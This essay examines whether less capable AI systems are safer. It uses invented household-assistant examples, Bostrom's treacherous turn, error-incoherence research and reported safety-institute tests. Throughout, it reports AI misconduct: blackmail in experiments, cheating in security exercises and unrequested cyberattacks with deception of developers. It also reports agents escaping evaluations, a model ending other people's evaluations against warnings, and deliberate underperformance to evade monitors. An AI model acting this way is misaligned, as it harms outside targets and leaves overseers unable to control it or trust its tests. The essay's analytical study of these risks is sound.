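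It is still not certain whether a system without general intelligence could take control. Computer viruses are hard to switch off, but they cannot adapt to every new defence or govern anything. A more serious possibility is a system that is excellent at breaking into computers and manipulating people but poor at most other things. It would lack general intelligence on a strict definition but have several of the abilities needed to take control. The language models that resorted to blackmail in experiments are not examples, because they were among the most capable and general systems of their time. Nobody has shown that a narrower system could manage without their other abilities.

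Under the narrower meaning, the family can rule out only a takeover. All four cases, including a nuclear war started by people who believed a false alarm, could happen even if the systems in them were guaranteed never to take over.

The conclusion also doesn't cover damage that builds up slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as an open takeover by an uncontrollable machine, and accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society's institutions. They doubt that the accumulated harms would threaten humanity's existence, but they consider these harms, which include growing inequality and the loss of a free press, extremely serious. A weak system can contribute to them even if it follows all its instructions.

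The same assistant could also harm people in other households. Suppose that 100,000 households use it, and that one in 50 receives a letter this year that, like the daughter's letter from the refuge, would put someone at risk if another family member heard it. If the assistant reads out 30 per cent of these letters, it will expose 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 600 people. These figures are also invented, but an assistant without general intelligence could cause harm on this scale.

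## How risk changes with capability

A family that accepts that some weak systems do serious harm might still believe that less capable systems usually do less of it. Expected harm depends on how often people use a system, how often it goes wrong and how much damage each failure does. Greater capability tends to make failures rarer. But a more capable system can also do more damage when it fails, and people give it more to do. Invented figures for three household assistants show how these changes can combine:

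| What the assistant does | Tasks a year | Chance of a serious mistake | Cost of a mistake | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the post | 100 | 20% | $50 | $1,000 |
| Also answers it | 300 | 2% | $100 | $600 |
| Also runs the bank account | 1,000 | 0.5% | $1,000 | $5,000 |

The second assistant costs the family less than the first because its serious mistakes are ten times rarer, while the number of tasks multiplied by the cost of a mistake is only six times larger. The third assistant's serious mistakes are four times rarer than the second's, but the number of tasks multiplied by the cost of a mistake is about 33 times larger. The third assistant therefore costs the family the most, even though it would look the safest to someone who checked only the error rate.

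### Bostrom's reversal

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a future in which, for years, driverless trucks occasionally crash and military drones sometimes fire on civilians. Investigators trace the accidents to the machines' poor judgement, so engineers build more intelligent ones, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. Researchers then test a new, generally intelligent machine in a sandbox, isolated from the outside world. Its behavior improves as its intelligence grows, so they release it, and the result is a disaster.

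Bostrom writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." He calls the sudden change a treacherous turn. It could be strategic, since a weak machine with bad goals gains nothing by attacking people who can switch it off, and may cooperate until it is strong enough to win. It could also happen without early deception. A machine whose goal is to make its sponsor happy will do useful work at first because it has no better method, but it may later work out how to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. In both cases the machine behaves well because it is weak, so its good record is a poor guide to what it will do when it is strong.

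Ben Goertzel, who proposed the Value Learning Thesis, expects that a machine with bad values would at first be clumsy at hiding them and would give itself away before it became good at deception. He calls this a sordid stumble. *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, gives a reason to doubt this. Many tasks reward a machine for becoming more capable, but few reward it for having exactly the goals that people have. Its abilities might therefore improve much faster than its values, leaving little time for a revealing mistake.

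Anthropic has used reasoning like Goertzel's about its own models. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released to a small group of customers in April 2026. It argues that earlier models were too poor at concealment to hide dangerous goals reliably through heavy use, so the absence of warning signs is evidence that they had no such goals. It gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a larger jump in ability than previous releases. The argument is therefore weakest after a large jump in ability, when Bostrom's warning matters most.

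Bostrom's account supports the diary argument only above the turning point, where a less capable machine is safer. Below it, a less capable machine is more dangerous because its judgement is poor. For example, the less intelligent of two driverless trucks is more likely to crash. If the household assistant is below the turning point, its failure to understand about the letters is a reason to trust it less with the post.

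### Better conduct and higher risk

Mythos Preview resembles the third assistant in the table. Anthropic describes it as apparently its best-aligned model to date, meaning roughly that its conduct came closest to what the company intended. Yet Anthropic rated the overall risk from the model's autonomous actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was significantly more capable than its predecessors, and people gave it more work to do on its own.

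The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's comparison of the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people follow an expert up harder mountains.

Anthropic estimates this risk from the chance that a model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. If better training halved the chance of an attempt but greater skill tripled the chance of success, successful harmful actions would become one and a half times as common, so the model would be more dangerous even though it behaved better.

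Conduct seems to be improving in some respects. Anthropic found substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions in Claude Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether five models would break the rules of computer-security exercises. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent and Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. The rates didn't rise with capability, and one of the most capable models had the lowest. But a model that breaks rules slightly less often can still do more damage if it is much better at breaking into computers.

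### Whether failures become more random

The kind of failure may change as well as the rate. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

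Suppose two assistants should each set the heating to 20 degrees. The first chooses 24 every night, so its squared bias is 4² = 16, its variance is zero, and its error-incoherence is 0. The second chooses 16 on half the nights and 24 on the rest. Its average is right, so its bias is zero, but its variance is 16 and its error-incoherence is 1. The first assistant behaves as if it had the wrong goal, and the second as if it had an intermittent fault.

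In most cases, the researchers gave each model the same task at least 30 times. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, programming problems and questions about how an AI should behave. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest questions, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

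Random error can make up a larger share of a model's total error even when the amount of random error is smaller. If a small model has a total error of 100, of which 40 is random, and a large model has a total error of 20, of which 12 is random, the random share rises from 40 to 60 per cent while the amount of random error falls by more than two thirds. So the finding doesn't mean that larger models are more erratic overall.

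In a further experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Averaging many attempts reduced the variance, but a system acting in the world often can't take back its first attempt, such as a reply an assistant has already sent to a bank.

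The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This counts somewhat against Bostrom's treacherous turn, which requires a machine to keep to a plan for a long time. But the tasks had well-defined right answers, and the researchers worry that consistent error could come to dominate as models improve if developers have specified a goal badly. Bostrom's example of the sponsor with electrodes in his brain involves a badly specified goal.

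### Attacks that nobody asked for

In September 2026 AISI published a comparison of three OpenAI models in simulated security tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated outside targets in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the rates do not describe the public product. The model may also have behaved differently in some runs because it noticed signs of a simulation.

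For this kind of risk, the weaker models were safer. OpenAI's own tests seem to show the opposite. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misconduct.

Part of the difference may reflect how often attempts succeed, since the figures count only completed attacks. If Sol attempted an attack in 60 per cent of runs and succeeded in 10.5 per cent of those attempts, it would complete an attack in 6.3 per cent of runs. If Astra attempted an attack in only 40 per cent of runs but succeeded in 73 per cent of those attempts, it would complete an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. These attempt and success rates are invented, and success rates can't be the whole explanation,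 because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models.

The tests also covered different situations. OpenAI's figures cover ordinary programming work, while AISI used earlier incidents to decide what to look for. A new model could easily misbehave less in everyday work but more in a few unusual situations. OpenAI was also assessing its own product.

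Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In the test about the neighbour's ladder, asking whether the owner agrees is a sign of competence. Astra did better than the older models by that standard and also completed more attacks.

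The same figures show a limit of the Hot Mess measure. If AISI's runs are repeated attempts at one task, with zero attacks as the right answer, Astra's squared bias is 0.292² ≈ 0.085 and its variance is 0.292 × 0.708 ≈ 0.207. Variance therefore makes up about 71 per cent of its error, and its misconduct counts as mostly incoherent. But Help Net Security describes attacks in which Astra invented identities, deceived developers and argued against accurate security reviews, all towards one goal. The measure compares separate runs, so it doesn't detect whether a single run was purposeful, and one purposeful run may be enough to do the damage.

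AISI has also seen misconduct outside a simulation. It ran one security challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of them an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its misuse filters off. These actions show that the misconduct in simulations is not merely play-acting, but the counts can't be used to rank the models because they aren't rates per run.

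### Help for people who mean harm

A model can also increase risk by helping someone else do harm. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes another AISI test, in which GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and a lower price lets more people use an ability more often.

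AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network was small, nobody was defending it, and a fault in its setup gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. So the test doesn't establish that the models could break into a real organisation with an alert security team. It is much stronger as a comparison between models, because Sol failed at something the other two did reliably.

The evidence from biology is less clear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. Of the participants, 76 could use the internet but no language models, and the other 77 could also use leading models with safety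 filters off.

Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) without them. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The help was modest at best, though, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Leading models were already outperforming experts on written biology tests, so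 those tests greatly overstated how much the models could help a beginner in a laboratory.

The British government has drawn a less reassuring conclusion from AISI's work. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* listed among its headline findings that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before. This may be compatible with the trial, since help with one procedure does not necessarily enable a beginner to complete a whole sequence of them.

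In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic passes a very broad range of biology questions from Claude Fable 5 to the older, less capable Opus 4.8. This safety measure makes sense if the weaker model would be less useful to someone planning harm. It is evidence of what Anthropic fears, but it doesn't replace repeating the trial with newer models.

### Whether weak systems get important jobs

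Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a machine without common sense would fail in minor jobs first, which gives a different reason to think weak systems are safe. If they are right, weak systems do little harm because their early failures stop people from using them for anything important.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use the history of self-driving cars to argue that AI develops more slowly where mistakes can hurt people. The game-playing program AlphaZero could learn from millions of games against itself in a few hours, because losing a game hurts nobody. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers had to show at each stage that the cars were safe enough for the next. Companies that took more risks also tended to do worse. Cruise lost its licence and shut down, and Uber sold its self-driving unit, while the more cautious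 Waymo pulled ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was a large part of the reason.

Developers sometimes fail to test for problems that would be easy to find. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved bizarrely in long conversations, which its developers had apparently not expected anyone to have. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Neither failure did great harm. Rare failures are harder to find. If a system makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 jobs, a trial of 500 jobs has about a 95 per cent chance of revealing no such mistakes, but the system would make about 100 of them in a million jobs.

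The filter also depends on whether a failure hurts those responsible for the system. When a self-driving car hits someone, the company that built it is easy to identify and suffers at once. Social media companies face less of this pressure because their harms are hard to trace, and Narayanan and Kapoor add that regulators have been slow to act. Robodebt had an even weaker filter, since its mistakes hurt the people it wrongly billed and not the officials who had seen the test results.

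Organisations may also keep using a system that lacks common sense in some respect if it is useful enough in others. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that a researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model ended every similar evaluation on the server, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. This is close to the literal-minded behaviour that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to disqualify a machine. They could reply that testing exposed the fault in an early version, but Anthropic says that the released model still sometimes takes concerning actions to get round obstacles, and its staff use it heavily because it is so good at other things.

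Some of the recent harm happened during testing. AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions took place in an evaluation, and Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from another evaluation before they breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Testing can protect the public from a dangerous system only if the system stays contained during the test.

Open release almost entirely removes the filter that early failures provide. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run it, including people who have no interest in trying it on minor jobs first, and they may be able to remove its safeguards. One possible defence is to leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data. AISI found this effective in protein models, but the protection may not last if someone trains the model further. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right to prefer defences outside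 the model, but relying on those defences means accepting that early failures will not keep a weak or reckless system away from people who want to use it.

### What a failed dialogue test shows

Suppose a family chooses an assistant at random from 100 systems, 10 of which are dangerous, so there is a 10 per cent chance that theirs is dangerous. They then explain about the diary, and the assistant fails with the letters. How much safer should they feel?

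In a hypothetical group of 100 systems, 10 are dangerous. If 10 per cent of the dangerous systems and 60 per cent of the harmless ones fail the test, one dangerous system and 54 harmless ones fail. A failing system then has about a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, so failure is reassuring. But many dangerous systems may be narrow tools that do one job on a large scale and can't discuss anything. If 70 per cent of the dangerous systems fail for that reason, seven of the 61 failing systems are dangerous. The chance is then about 11 per cent, slightly higher than the 10 per cent before the test.

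| | If 10% of dangerous systems fail | If 70% of dangerous systems fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems that fail | 1 | 7 |
| Harmless systems that fail | 54 | 54 |
| Chance that a failing system is dangerous | 2% | 11% |
| Chance that a passing system is dangerous | 20% | 8% |

In general,

odds of danger after a failure = odds before × (failure rate of dangerous systems / failure rate of harmless systems).

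Suppose the odds that a system is dangerous start at 10 to 90, or 1/9. If dangerous systems fail a test 10% of the time and harmless ones fail 60% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.6, which lowers them to 1/54. If dangerous systems instead fail 70% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.6, which raises them to 7/54. A failure is therefore reassuring only if dangerous systems fail less often than harmless ones. If both groups fail equally often, a failure leaves the odds unchanged.

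The first column is more realistic if "dangerous" means able to take control from people, which would require a broad understanding of them. In that column, an assistant that passes is twice as likely to be dangerous as one chosen at random, which is awkward for the companion claim. The second column is closer to the truth if "dangerous" means able to cause serious harm. Debt calculators and drug-discovery programs would all fail, because they can't understand an explanation of privacy.

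The family can improve on both columns by using what else they know. If the assistant is a language model, they should compare it only with other language models, not with debt calculators. They should also consider what it will be doing, because a model that makes mistakes about privacy may be harmless when it suggests recipes but quite harmful when it reads the post aloud.

A capable system could also fail on purpose. Bostrom mentions that a machine might malfunction in a reassuring way if that served its goals. In tests where researchers pushed Astra to evade their monitors, OpenAI found that it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. A household assistant has no obvious reason to feign confusion about letters, so deliberate failure probably doesn't explain the mother's result. The possibility matters more for developers, who may restrict a model or delay its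 release if it does too well in a test of dangerous abilities.

### How long a system stays weak

Even a reliable finding that a system is weak may soon be out of date. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose parameters anyone can download, performed about as well in computer security as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

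At the newer rate, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 abilities between January and April 2027. This is a rough projection for a single field, and the gap could widen again. Still, the fact that today's open models can't do what Astra did in AISI's tests may be reassuring for only a few more months.

A model can also become more capable without further training. Evaluators usually limit how much computing power a model may use on a task, and AISI found that raising the limit lets the model complete harder tasks. So a model that looks weak in a short test may do considerably better for someone who pays for a longer attempt.

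A household assistant can change even more abruptly, because its developer may replace the underlying model overnight while keeping the same name and voice. The mother's test in spring would then be evidence about the old model, which no longer sorts her post. The new model might understand why the letters are private, but it might also be able to log in to the family's bank account, which the old one could not do.
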